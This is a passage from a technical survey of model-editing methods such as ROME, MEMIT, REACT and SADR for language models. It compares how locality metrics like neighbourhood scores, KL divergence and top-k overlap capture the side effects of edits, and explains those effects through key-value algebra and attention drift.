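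The scoring rules also differ, but they can't be the main reason. Zhang and colleagues tested both procedures on GPT-J with the same scoring rule, and fine-tuning scored 56 with the limit and 5 without it. The success rates are consistent with this reading. Yao and colleagues' "FT-L" gave the new answer on 98 percent of reworded CounterFact prompts, about as often as plain fine-tuning in EVOKE and twice as often as the constrained version.

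A second disagreement is harder to resolve. Yao and colleagues also asked GPT-J about other properties of the edited subject, such as which country Grant Hill represents in sport after an edit to the sport he plays. ROME left 79 percent of these answers unchanged and MEMIT 87 percent. EVOKE's Subject Specificity task tests nearly the same thing on the same model. In that task, the right answer was more probable than the new object on only 7 percent of prompts after ROME and 18 percent after MEMIT.

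The two tests differ in their edits, scoring rules and prompt form. Yao and colleagues used complete questions written by GPT-4, while the EVOKE prompts are unfinished sentences that look more like the sentence used to make the edit. If the form of the prompt matters that much, a subject-in-context test that uses only one form could give very misleading results about an editor. Finding out would require running both sets of prompts under one scoring rule.

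### Newer editors and newer models

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed an editor, *REACT*, to reduce this kind of overfitting. REACT gathers pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they contain the old or the new object, and uses the model's internal states on them to compute a direction that represents the change of fact. When a classifier labels an input as related to the edit, REACT shifts the internal states along that direction without changing the model's weights.

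*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran the older editors on more recent models. It reports how often the new object beats the right answer, so the table shows how often the right answer beats the new object, to match the other scores. All figures are Prefix Distraction scores in percent, and a dash means the study has no result.

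| Editor | Llama 3.1 8B (Zhong and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 7B (Zhong and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B (Ye and colleagues) | Mistral 7B (Ye and colleagues) | Qwen3.5 9B (Ye and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 69 | 70 | 64 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| MEND | 51 | 50 | 19 | 33 | 8 |
| ROME | – | – | 55 | 63 | 57 |
| MEMIT | 26 | 58 | 28 | 47 | 54 |
| MELO | 53 | 70 | – | – | – |
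| GRACE | 69 | 71 | – | – | – |
| REACT | 74 | 76 | – | – | – |

REACT has the highest scores, but a score of 74 is hard to judge because Zhong and colleagues give no figures for the unedited models. Ye and colleagues report 69 for unedited Llama 3.1. GRACE also scores 69 on that model, as expected, since its edits hardly ever apply outside the exact edit prompt. In Zhong and colleagues' CounterFact tests, models edited with GRACE gave the new answer on about 1 percent of reworded prompts, compared with more than 80 percent for REACT.

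If the two set-ups are comparable, the false statement influenced the model less after the REACT edit than before it, which is again a failure of locality that raises the score. REACT also had some advantage because it was trained on records from CounterFact, the dataset from which EVOKE takes its Prefix Distraction prompts.

This way of scoring can miss damage from editors such as MELO, which adds small trained modules to the model. On Llama 3.1, MELO gave the right answer a probability of only 8 percent, compared with 23 percent for GRACE, which behaves almost like the unedited model. MELO still scored as harmless because it gave the new object an average of only 2.6 percent, the lowest of any editor in the comparison. Much of the probability had gone to other words, as it had to "Vatican" after the Louvre edit.

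The two studies report similar figures for MEMIT with Llama 3.1 (26 and 28) but very different ones for MEND (51 and 19). MEND relies on networks that the researcher has to train first, so differences in that training may explain the gap.

ROME's results look much better on newer models than on GPT-J. On Qwen3.5, Ye and colleagues found that putting the false statement in front of neighbourhood prompts lowered the unedited model's score from 86 to 64. After ROME edits, it lowered the score from 82 to 57. Subtracting the unedited model's drop, as in the correction used for CounterFact+, leaves an extra drop of only 3 points, compared with 26 on GPT-J. The extra drop is 4 points on Mistral and 9 on Llama 3.1. MEMIT's results are more mixed, with extra drops of 5 points on Qwen3.5, 18 on Mistral and 34 on Llama 3.1.

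Model size or general ability may partly explain this. On Qwen1.5, a much older model with half a billion parameters, both editors show an extra drop of about 21 points. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues had seen signs of this trend among their three models, but were cautious about it because the unedited models also improved with size.

Copying, however, persists. Zhang and colleagues found that unedited Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, gave the new object 16 percent after the false statement, three times as much as GPT-2 XL did. Editing with ROME raised this only to 23 percent. On such a model, a score reported without the unedited baseline would be quite misleading, since most of it would come from copying.

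Some of MEMIT's damage may come from the large step size it uses to search for a new internal representation of the subject. ROME uses the same step size, and most later methods of this family copied it. Ye and colleagues found that the large steps push the representation far outside its normal range, even with a limit on its size. They cut the step size to a fiftieth and allowed more steps. On Llama 3.1, this simple change beat MEMIT with Zhang and colleagues' LTI remedy on every measure they compared, including Prefix Distraction. Published scores for MEMIT therefore depend on the chosen settings as much as on the method.

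These tests may also not resemble ordinary use, because they all have the model continue plain text, whereas people mostly use current models through a chat format. Ye and colleagues found that edited models handled multi-step questions much better in a chat format than the usual probability scores suggested. They tested only such questions, so we don't yet know whether a chat format would also reduce Prefix Distraction.

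The improvement on newer models doesn't extend to prompts about the edited subject. On Qwen3.5, the new object beat the right answer on 6 percent of Subject Specificity prompts before editing, 67 percent after ROME and 75 percent after MEMIT. Mentioning Spike Hughes just before a sentence about Max Mosley may no longer do much harm, but a question about Hughes's profession is still likely to bring up Philadelphia. On the plain neighbourhood prompts, which ask about other people and never mention Hughes, the new object beat the right answer 14 percent of the time before the same edits and only 18 to 19 percent after.

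## Why an edit acts only once its subject is mentioned

After a ROME edit, a model answers questions about other subjects almost as it did before, but it tends to answer almost any question about the edited subject with the new object. Both effects follow from how ROME writes an edit into the model.

### The edited layer as a store of keys and values

The models in these experiments are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a state, for each token and passes the states through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention copies information from the states of earlier tokens into a token's state. The MLP works on each token separately. It expands the token's state into a longer vector $k$, then multiplies $k$ by a weight matrix $W$. The layer adds the output, $Wk$, to the token's state.

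ROME changes only the matrix $W$. Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a store in which the key $k$ encodes a subject and the value $v = Wk$ contains the information retrieved about that subject. Unlike a database, a matrix returns a value for every key, and similar values for similar keys.

To insert a fact, ROME needs a key $k_*$ for the edited subject and a value $v_*$ that makes the model predict the new object. It then finds the matrix $\hat W$ that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and otherwise fits the old contents as closely as possible:

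$$\min_{\hat W} \; \|\hat W K - V\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

The columns of $K$ are the old keys and those of $V$ are their values. Nobody has a list of the keys that a model learned in training, but the solution needs only the matrix $C = KK^T$, which records how large the entries of the keys tend to be and how they vary together. Meng and colleagues estimate it, up to a constant factor, from 100,000 keys computed on Wikipedia text. The solution is

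$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

The superscript $T$ turns a column of numbers into a row. $\Lambda$ is a vector that points from the subject's old value, $Wk_*$, to its new one.

### How much of the edit reaches another subject

Multiplying $\hat W$ and $W$ by any key $k$ and subtracting gives the effect of the edit on that key:

$$\hat W k - W k = a(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad a(k) = \frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

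The bracketed term is the full edit. Every key receives it multiplied by that key's own fraction $a(k)$, which is 1 for the edited subject's key.

For other subjects, $C^{-1}$ keeps the fraction small by discounting whatever is common in ordinary text. Suppose a key had only two entries, one that is high for many French public figures and one that is high only for Danielle Darrieux. Darrieux's key is $(1, 1)$ and Montesquieu's is $(1, 0)$. If the first entry's average square over ordinary text is 19 times the second's, and the two do not vary together, then

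$$a(\text{Montesquieu}) = \frac{1/19}{1/19 + 1} = 0.05$$

Without $C^{-1}$ the fraction would be a half.

The Neighbourhood Score can easily miss a change that is 0.05 of the full edit. Suppose the full edit multiplies the odds of English against French by 20,000 for Darrieux, and the later layers pass changes on in proportion, which is only roughly true. For Montesquieu, 0.05 of that change multiplies the odds by about 1.6. If French led English by 12 to 1 before the edit, it still leads by about 7 to 1 afterwards, so the prompt passes.

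ROME's formula minimises interference with other keys, which is exactly what a neighbourhood prompt measures. A good score is therefore expected, and it gives little information about text that contains the edited subject.

### The edit comes before the question

A transformer works from left to right, so a token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it. ROME takes its key at the last token of the subject's name, so nothing after "Danielle Darrieux" can affect the key. Whether the text continues with "was born in" or with "appeared in many films. The native language of Montesquieu is", the edited layer writes the full change into the state at Darrieux's name, and every later token can draw on it through attention. A plain neighbourhood prompt doesn't mention Darrieux, so it contains no such state.

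In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) show that when ROME changes the footballer Marco Reus's citizenship to Britain, the model also gives British answers to questions about his wife and other matters. To find where a model processes the relation, they garbled the relation words and restored internal outputs one at a time, much as Meng and colleagues had done with the subject. In GPT-2 XL, restoring an output at the last token of the prompt raised the right answer's probability by 2.2 points on average, while restoring one anywhere else raised it by less than 0.1. Information about the relation built up at that last token until about the 36th of 48 layers. ROME makes its change at an earlier token and in an earlier layer, so the change cannot depend on a relation that comes after the name.

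Liu and colleagues' own editor, RETS, instead makes the edit at the last token of the prompt. This protects other facts about the subject, but on its own it damages facts about other subjects with the same relation, which neighbourhood prompts can detect. Liu and colleagues therefore had to add a term that distinguishes between subjects.

ROME's edits are also designed to work in the middle of a text, since an edit that worked only at the start would be of little use. ROME computes $k_*$ as an average over short random passages that end with the subject's name, and it optimizes $v_*$ to make the new object likely when such passages come before the edit prompt. The search for $v_*$ has only one safeguard for other text, a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Danielle Darrieux is a". Nothing in the search discourages the new object in a later sentence about somebody else.

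Because $k_*$ is an average, the key in any particular text differs from it somewhat, so $a = 1$ is an idealisation. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured the same kind of overlap in Llama 2, scaled so that the original key gets 1. Adding 512 tokens of unrelated text reduced the overlap to between 0.2 and 0.9. ROME's edits still worked about 90 percent of the time with such text, so part of the full change is often enough.

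Rewording the subject's name, for example from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia", usually brought the overlap below 0.4, and success fell to just over 60 percent. A test that uses another name for the edited subject could therefore miss some of the damage. Damage is also possible without the subject's name, since Yan and colleagues found unrelated passages with a high overlap, such as one ending in "Kobe" for an edit to Michael Jordan.

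### How far this applies to MEMIT and other editors

MEMIT also takes its keys at the last token of the subject's name and averages them over random passages, so it too makes its changes before the model reaches the question. The formula for one layer, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, is

$$\Delta = R K_1^T (C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}$$

$\Delta$ is the change to the matrix, the columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the edited subjects, and $R$ holds the differences between their new and old values. $C_0$ is the average of $kk^T$ over ordinary text, multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly the method protects old associations. For a single edit with key $k_1$ and value change $r$, the effect on any key $k$ works out to

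$$\Delta k = \frac{q}{1+q}\,a(k)\,r, \qquad q = k_1^T C_0^{-1} k_1$$

This is ROME's fraction $a(k)$, reduced by the same factor for every key. It is smaller because MEMIT balances fitting the new fact against preserving the old ones, whereas ROME fits the new fact exactly.

With many edits, a key receives a share of each one, so a neighbour that overlaps slightly with each of 2,000 edited subjects may change considerably. This could be why MEMIT's neighbourhood scores fall after thousands of edits but barely change after one. MEMIT also spreads its changes over several layers (six in GPT-J). Each layer has its own keys, and changes in one layer alter the keys in the next, so no single fraction describes the whole edit.

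The derivation does not cover fine-tuning or MEND. Both start from a gradient that sums contributions from every token in the edit prompt, including words like "mother tongue" and "is". Neighbourhood prompts share those words, so the edit can affect these prompts even though they don't name the subject. This is consistent with the very low Neighbourhood Score of plain fine-tuning. The derivation also does not cover SERAC or IKE, which don't change the model's weights.

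### Three models, with and without the subject

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, compared prompts with and without the edited subject on 1,683 facts, drawn in equal proportions from CounterFact and a Wikidata-based set that also lists other facts about each subject. They used GPT-4 to filter out prompts whose answers might reasonably change with the edit. For example, an edit that makes Carl Bosch a Canadian citizen may reasonably change his birthplace, but not his gender.

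Each test used a single edit, made with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, a relative of MEMIT that handles the contributions of attention and the MLP separately. The scores below are the percentage of prompts on which the right answer is more probable than the edit's new object. As before, the extra drop is the edited model's drop minus the unedited model's, in percentage points. It is calculated from unrounded scores.

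| Model | Editor | Plain neighbourhood prompts | Edited statement in front | Extra drop | Other facts about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | None | 82 | 62 | – | 80 |
| GPT-J (6B) | ROME | 80 | 30 | 29 | 12 |
| GPT-J (6B) | MEMIT | 81 | 38 | 23 | 26 |
| GPT-J (6B) | PMET | 81 | 40 | 21 | 28 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | None | 87 | 64 | – | 93 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | ROME | 82 | 52 | 7 | 29 |
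| Llama 3 (8B) | MEMIT | 83 | 31 | 29 | 17 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | PMET | 81 | 32 | 26 | 20 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | None | 81 | 58 | – | 84 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | ROME | 73 | 9 | 42 | 15 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | MEMIT | 77 | 16 | 39 | 35 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | PMET | 74 | 7 | 44 | 12 |

On GPT-J, none of the editors lowered the plain score by more than about two points. The plain prompts did register some damage in the other two models, up to six points in Llama 3 and eight in GPT-NeoX, but far less than the prompts that mention the subject. (Two of the paper's tables repeat the Llama 3 results in the row for MEMIT on GPT-J. The table above uses its main comparison instead.)

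Model size does not explain the differences between models, although the largest model, GPT-NeoX, has the largest extra drops. Wang and colleagues also tested ROME on two other Llama models, where the extra drop was 8 points with 1.1 billion parameters and 6 points with 13 billion. ROME seems to do less harm of this kind in Llama models of any size, but the experiments don't show why.

The probabilities show a similar pattern. After ROME edits, GPT-J assigned an average probability of 48.4 percent to the new object and 3.3 percent to the right answer on questions about other properties of the subject. When the edited statement preceded a neighbourhood prompt, the averages were 24.9 and 10.5 percent.

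Wang and colleagues also used PIQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday physical reasoning unrelated to the edited facts. PMET edits lowered GPT-NeoX's accuracy from 78 to 77 percent without the edited statement, but from 76 to 65 percent when the statement preceded the question. GPT-J showed no real loss, so edits do not damage such distant tasks in every model.

Two further checks had mixed results. On the full CounterFact set, ROME scored 78 on plain prompts and 29 with the statement in front, nearly the same as in the smaller sample. On a mix of zsRE questions and recent Wikipedia facts, the statement mattered much less. With the statement in front, the unedited model already scored 35, and ROME lowered this to 32. The score for other facts about the subject still fell from 68 to 19.

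### Attention drift

The key derivation shows where ROME makes the edit, but whether the model uses it at the end of an unrelated sentence depends on attention. An attention module has several heads, and each head assigns a weight to every token so far. Each head's weights add up to 1 and determine how much information from each token goes into the current one.

Wang and colleagues first looked for the parts of the network that carry the damage. They ran the unedited GPT-J on prompts that began with the edited statement and replaced some of its internal outputs with those from a ROME-edited copy. The complete edit lowered the probability of the right answer by 5.26 points. Replacing the MLP outputs in six layers near the edit lowered it by up to 4.59 points, and replacing the attention outputs at the last token in six middle-to-upper layers lowered it by up to 3.74. These effects overlap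 because the edit first changes the MLP's output, and attention then carries that change to the end of the prompt.

They then compared the last token's attention weights before and after the edit. They call the change attention drift and measure it with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Over the test prompts, total drift correlated with the new object's probability at 0.49 when the edited statement came first and at 0.62 for other facts about the subject. The size of the change in the subject's state correlated much more weakly with that probability, at 0.01 and 0.31 respectively.

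Wang and colleagues conclude that the main trigger of the failures is a few attention heads that give far too much weight to the last token of the subject's name. The correlations support this only weakly. The largest change in any one head's weight on that token, added up over the layers, correlated with the failures at 0.55 and 0.53 on the two kinds of prompt. This correlation was stronger than that of total drift for prompts with the statement in front, but weaker for prompts about other facts about the subject. A correlation of 0.55 leaves about 70 percent of the variation unexplained, and drift could accompany the failures without causing them.

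### What patching shows about the cause

To test whether drift causes the failures, Wang and colleagues ran the unedited model on each prompt and saved its attention weights. They then ran the edited model on the same prompt and forced it to use the saved weights in ten consecutive layers, leaving the edit in place.

When the edited statement came before the prompt, patching the middle-to-upper layers cut the new object's probability by 54 percent and raised the right answer's by 29 percent. For other facts about the subject, the new object's probability fell by 90 percent and the right answer's rose by 739 percent. The 739 percent rise starts from a very low base, but it is still hard to reconcile with the averages for the whole test set. There, it would take the right answer's probability from 3.3 percent to about 28 percent, three times its level in the unedited model. The patching experiment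 may have used different prompts.

In a more targeted version of the experiment, they restored only the values that set the last token's attention to the end of the subject's name. This worked nearly as well as restoring all the weights, and it is better evidence that attention to the name matters most than the correlations are.

Patching is an intervention, so it can show that much of the failure depends causally on the changed attention weights once the edit is in place. It doesn't show that the problem begins in attention. The edited layer changes the subject's state, which both draws more attention and contains the new object for attention to copy. Turning the attention down reduces the copying, whichever of these changes contributes more to the failure. Patching also doesn't account for the 46 percent of the new object's probability that remained when the edited statement came first.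 Some of that is ordinary copying from the statement, which an unedited model does too.

It is also unclear whether an edit could work without the drift. Wang and colleagues tested this with 100 ROME edits on GPT-2 XL, changing the search for $v_*$ so that it could not make progress by shifting attention weights. About half of the facts still reached a probability above 95 percent. For these easier facts, the score with the edited statement in front rose from 16 with the original search to 40, compared with 56 in the unedited model, and the edit held on 91 percent of reworded prompts instead of all of them. For the harder half, the score rose from 9 to 38, but the share of successful edits fell from 98 to 71 percent. ROME's search seems to draw attention to the subject as a shortcut for most facts, although this is necessary only for some.

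Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, argue that ROME and MEMIT edits succeed through excess attention. They trained a single mask that sets 4.5 to 15 percent of an edited layer's weights to zero, and applied it to edits outside its training set. The original object again became more probable than the new one in 68 to 82 percent of cases, depending on the editor and model. The mask removed the excess contribution from attention in later layers and left most of the MLP contributions unchanged. This suggests that the edit had suppressed the old fact without erasing it. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) likewise reports that some later attention heads in edited models still carry the original answer to the end of the prompt.

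When Holmov and colleagues kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent. They conclude that edits need the excess attention. This conclusion is probably too strong, because more than a third of the edits still succeeded, and a mask that removes so many weights may hinder editing in other ways. But if most edits rely on the excess attention, any method that limits how much attention the subject gets should also weaken the edit.

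### Restraining attention and what it costs

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), adds a penalty to the search for $v_*$. With $\mathcal{L}(z)$ for the editor's usual objective at a candidate value $z$, the search becomes

$$v_* = \arg\min_z \Big[\mathcal{L}(z) + \gamma\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{l}\sum_{h \in H_l} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(A_{l,h}(x_j)\,\|\,A^{z}_{l,h}(x_j)\big)\Big]$$

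Here $x_j$ is the edit prompt preceded by the $j$th random passage, and $A_{l,h}$ and $A^z_{l,h}$ are the last token's attention weights in head $h$ of layer $l$, without and with the edit. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The set $H_l$ contains only heads that give the subject more weight than any head in that layer did before the edit. Restraining every head gave worse results for both the edits and locality.

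The table shows each score without SADR and then with it, in percent.

| Model | Editor | Edit holds when reworded | Edited statement in front | Other facts about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.6 → 96.4 | 30 → 49 | 12 → 28 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 95.5 → 93.2 | 38 → 47 | 26 → 35 |
| GPT-J | PMET | 92.7 → 89.1 | 40 → 47 | 28 → 33 |
| Llama 3 | ROME | 99.5 → 96.9 | 52 → 59 | 29 → 48 |
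| Llama 3 | MEMIT | 99.5 → 98.9 | 31 → 46 | 17 → 35 |
| Llama 3 | PMET | 99.4 → 97.0 | 32 → 51 | 20 → 35 |
| GPT-NeoX | ROME | 98.8 → 96.1 | 9 → 35 | 15 → 35 |
| GPT-NeoX | MEMIT | 90.5 → 89.2 | 16 → 18 | 35 → 45 |
| GPT-NeoX | PMET | 95.2 → 93.1 | 7 → 12 | 12 → 25 |

Every locality score in the table improves but stays below the unedited model's, and the scores for other facts about the subject stay far below. Wang and colleagues suggest that the edit may also erase or obscure some of the model's original information about the subject, which restraining attention would not repair.

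The reported loss in edit performance is less than 3 percent. On GPT-J, though, the score on reworded prompts fell by 3.2 points with ROME and 3.6 with PMET. This score understates the loss because it only checks whether the new object is more probable than the original. With ROME on GPT-J, the new object's average probability on reworded prompts fell from 77 to 54 percent, but it was still more probable than the original object nearly every time, so the score fell only slightly.

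SADR also takes longer. For ROME, Wang and colleagues raised the number of search steps from 20 to 80. They report 9.65 seconds per edit with SADR and 7.80 without it. That increase seems too small for four times as many steps, so they may have timed runs with the same number of steps.

SADR works less well for other kinds of editor. When the edited statement came before the prompt, SADR raised the score of WISE, which stores edits in a side memory, from 6 to 13, and that of MEND from 5 to 7. MEND scored only 12 on the plain neighbourhood prompts, with or without SADR, as one might expect of an editor whose changes do not depend on the subject's name.

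SADR changed the plain neighbourhood score for ROME, MEMIT and PMET by less than two points on all three models. Someone who relied on that score alone would have little reason to use SADR.

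## Comparing whole output distributions before and after an edit

The neighbourhood test compares only two answers, so it misses changes such as the higher score that the Louvre edit gave to "Vatican". To detect them, a researcher can run the same prompt through the model before and after the edit and compare the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, usually with the KL divergence.

### KL divergence and its units

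Let $P(w)$ be the probability that the unedited model gives to token $w$ as the next one, and $Q(w)$ the probability after the edit. The KL divergence from the unedited to the edited distribution is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\ln\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

KL divergence is never negative and has no upper limit. It is measured in nats with the natural logarithm and in bits with base 2. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

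Suppose an edit has moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome, the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the vocabulary has only five tokens:

| Token | Before | After | Contribution to KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.457 |
| Rome | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.069 |
| London | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.069 |
| Vatican | 0.05 | 0.32 | −0.093 |
| One other token | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.058 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

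The prompt passes the neighbourhood test because Paris is still more probable than Rome. But the model's top answer is now Vatican, and the KL divergence is 0.42 nats. Since $e^{0.42}$ is about 1.5, the edit has divided the probability of tokens sampled from the unedited model by a geometric average of about 1.5.

Vatican is the most obvious sign of damage here, but its contribution to the KL is negative. KL in this direction weights each token by its probability before the edit, so most of the total comes from Paris's loss, and where that probability went barely affects the result. In the opposite direction, from the edited to the unedited distribution, the KL is 0.58 nats and Vatican contributes most of it. The editing papers discussed below all use the first direction.

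### Neighbourhood KL and a problem with its scale

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues averaged the KL divergence over CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts and called the result the Neighbourhood KL Divergence. They measured it on the plain prompts and on the CounterFact+ prompts, which begin with the edited statement. The original and edited models receive the same prompt, so the comparison needs no correction for copying from the prompt.

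The table gives their figures in millionths. The last two columns multiply them by 50,000, for a reason explained below.

| Model | Editor | Plain | With statement | Plain × 50,000 | With statement × 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | FT-L | 14 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| GPT-2 medium | ROME | 1.6 | 25 | 0.08 | 1.25 |
| GPT-2 XL | FT-L | 7.2 | 9.5 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 1.5 | 33 | 0.08 | 1.65 |
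| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 0.29 | 9.0 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| GPT-J | FT-L | 3.2 | 5.2 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 3.5 | 18 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 0.92 | 9.9 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

With ROME on GPT-J, the published KL divergence rises from 0.0000035 to 0.000018 when the statement comes first. In nats, either value would mean that the edited and unedited models were practically identical. On the same prompts, however, the original object's average lead over the new one fell from 11 percentage points to −12 after the edit. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL in nats is at least half the square of the total absolute change in probability. A 23-point shift in the lead requires a total change of at least 0.23, so the average KL must be at least $0.23^2/2$, or about 0.026 nats. This is more than a thousand times the published figure, so that figure cannot be the sum over the vocabulary that the paper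 defines.

The most likely explanation is that the code averaged over the vocabulary instead of summing. PyTorch, the library most such code uses, does this by default in its KL function. GPT-2 and GPT-J have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens, so the true value for ROME on GPT-J with the statement in front would be about 0.9 nats, which is plausible. *Detecting Edit Failures in LLMs*, the README for the code by Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), mentions extra evaluation scripts but does not explain how they average, so this remains an inference.

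The comparisons between editors hold either way, because the vocabularies are almost the same size. On GPT-J, putting the statement first multiplies the KL divergence by five for ROME and by eleven for MEMIT, but only by 1.6 for FT-L.

FT-L compares less well with MEMIT on KL than on the Neighbourhood Score. On GPT-2 XL with the statement in front, FT-L has the better score, 38 to 32, but MEMIT has a slightly lower KL. On the plain prompts for the same model, FT-L scores only six points below MEMIT, 71 to 77, but its KL is 25 times MEMIT's. FT-L must be changing many probabilities besides those of the two answers.

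### Reference answers that the model never gave

In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (January 2026), Liu and colleagues argue that locality tests should not use a dataset's reference answers. These answers are a substitute for the model's output before the edit, and Liu and colleagues wanted to know how often the two match.

An unedited 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 answered 2,000 locality queries from each of zsRE and CounterFact, and another model, GPT-5-nano, judged whether each response agreed with the reference. It judged that only 33 percent of the zsRE responses and 51 percent of the CounterFact responses did. GPT-5-nano is a small model and may have misjudged some responses, but its errors alone are unlikely to explain so much disagreement.

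On the CounterFact queries where Llama 3's response disagreed with the reference answer, the model still passed the usual two-answer comparison 81 percent of the time. To pass, it only had to assign the reference a higher probability than a false answer that CounterFact's designers had chosen for being improbable. Passing on such a query after an edit is therefore poor evidence that the edit preserved a piece of knowledge, because the model may never have had it.

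On zsRE, the usual score is the share of answer tokens that the model gets right under teacher forcing. Llama 3 scored 40.6 percent on the queries where it agreed with the reference and 37.6 percent where it disagreed. Liu and colleagues explain this by the fact that the earlier tokens in an answer help predict the later ones. A model given the token "Massachusetts" will probably continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

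Under exact matching, Llama 3 scored 0.5 percent even on the zsRE queries where GPT-5-nano had judged its response to agree, presumably because it answered in a full sentence or used different wording.

### Top-k overlap

Liu and colleagues' alternative is to compare the edited model with its own earlier behaviour, at the point where the prompt ends and the answer begins. They use KL for this, without claiming it as a new idea, and add a second measure that is easier to interpret. If $S_k(\theta)$ is the set of the $k$ most probable next tokens before the edit and $S_k(\theta^*)$ the set afterwards, the top-$k$ overlap is

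$$\frac{|S_k(\theta) \cap S_k(\theta^*)|}{k}$$

In the Eiffel Tower example, the top-1 overlap is zero because Vatican has replaced Paris in first place. The three most probable tokens were Paris, the other token and London before the edit, and Vatican, Paris and Rome after it. Only Paris appears in both lists, so the top-3 overlap is one third.

Top-1 overlap, averaged over many prompts, is the unchanged-prediction rule that Yao and colleagues used, applied to the first token of the answer. Larger values of $k$ also compare the next most likely tokens. The overlap ignores probabilities and the order of the top $k$ tokens. If Paris had fallen from 60 to 33 percent but stayed in first place, the top-1 overlap would still be perfect.

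Liu and colleagues present $k$ as a way to adjust how strict the test is, but its effect depends on the prompts. After 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3, increasing $k$ from 1 to 10 lowers the overlap on CounterFact from 77 to 74 percent and raises it on zsRE from 44 to 70 percent.

### Varying how strongly MEMIT protects old knowledge

Liu and colleagues also varied the constant in MEMIT's formula that protects old associations, here called $\lambda$. They made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 in a single batch, with $\lambda$ at its usual value of 15,000 and at values up to a hundred times larger and smaller. Scores on a good locality measure should get steadily worse as the protection weakens.

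All scores in the table are percentages, and the KL is in nats.

| $\lambda$ | CounterFact: Neighbourhood Score | CounterFact: KL | CounterFact: top-1 | zsRE: tokens correct | zsRE: KL | zsRE: top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 89.3 | 0 | 100 | 38.5 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 0.015 | 95.4 | 39.4 | 0.046 | 82.6 |
| 150,000 | 89.2 | 0.127 | 86.5 | 42.2 | 0.448 | 56.0 |
| 15,000 (usual) | 87.7 | 0.431 | 76.8 | 43.4 | 0.659 | 43.6 |
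| 1,500 | 87.2 | 0.539 | 74.3 | 43.1 | 0.761 | 38.4 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 0.552 | 74.1 | 42.9 | 1.032 | 29.4 |

Across the edited models, the Neighbourhood Score stays between 87.1 and 89.7 while the KL divergence grows from 0.015 to 0.552 nats. At the usual setting, the score is only 1.6 points below the unedited model's, but the most probable next token has changed on 23 percent of the prompts. Someone reading only the score would conclude that 2,000 edits had barely affected these facts.

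The zsRE score rises after editing, which is more misleading than if it had stayed the same. Every edited model predicts more reference tokens correctly than the unedited model, including the least protected one, whose top token changed on 71 percent of the questions.

This casts some doubt on Meng and colleagues' conclusion that zsRE misses the damage from edits because its questions are random. In this experiment, the same kind of question shows far more change than CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts when the researcher compares the edited model with the original, so the scoring was probably at least partly to blame. Some of the change may be harmless, though. The zsRE edits are questions with short answers, and 2,000 of them may teach the model to start with the answer. Exact matches with the reference rose from 0.2 to 5.2 percent in the same experiment, which fits that explanation.

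Liu and colleagues use Kendall's $\tau$ to summarise how well each measure follows the level of protection. It is the share of pairs of settings that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 means complete agreement. KL and top-$k$ overlap reach 1.00 on both datasets. Liu and colleagues call the correlation of the reference-based scores weak, which is fair for exact matches on CounterFact (0.20) but not for the Neighbourhood Score (0.87). The Neighbourhood Score gets only one of the 15 pairs from the six settings wrong, putting the most protected model 0.4 points above the unedited one, but its problem on Llama 3 is that it hardly changes between settings.

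The Neighbourhood Score varies more on other models than the 2.6-point range that makes it look useless on Llama 3. Over the same range of $\lambda$, it fell from 77.8 to 68.4 on GPT-2 XL and from 85.5 to 68.5 on Qwen2.5. It ordered all the settings correctly on Qwen2.5, but the KL ordered them less well on that model with zsRE ($\tau = 0.73$).

Liu and colleagues measure sensitivity by how much of its scale each score uses, but a wide range doesn't by itself make a score better, since a small difference is informative if the noise is smaller. They don't report the noise. They also don't report how many edits succeeded at each setting, so the most protected models may have low KL partly because some edits failed.

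### Ten editors under both kinds of score

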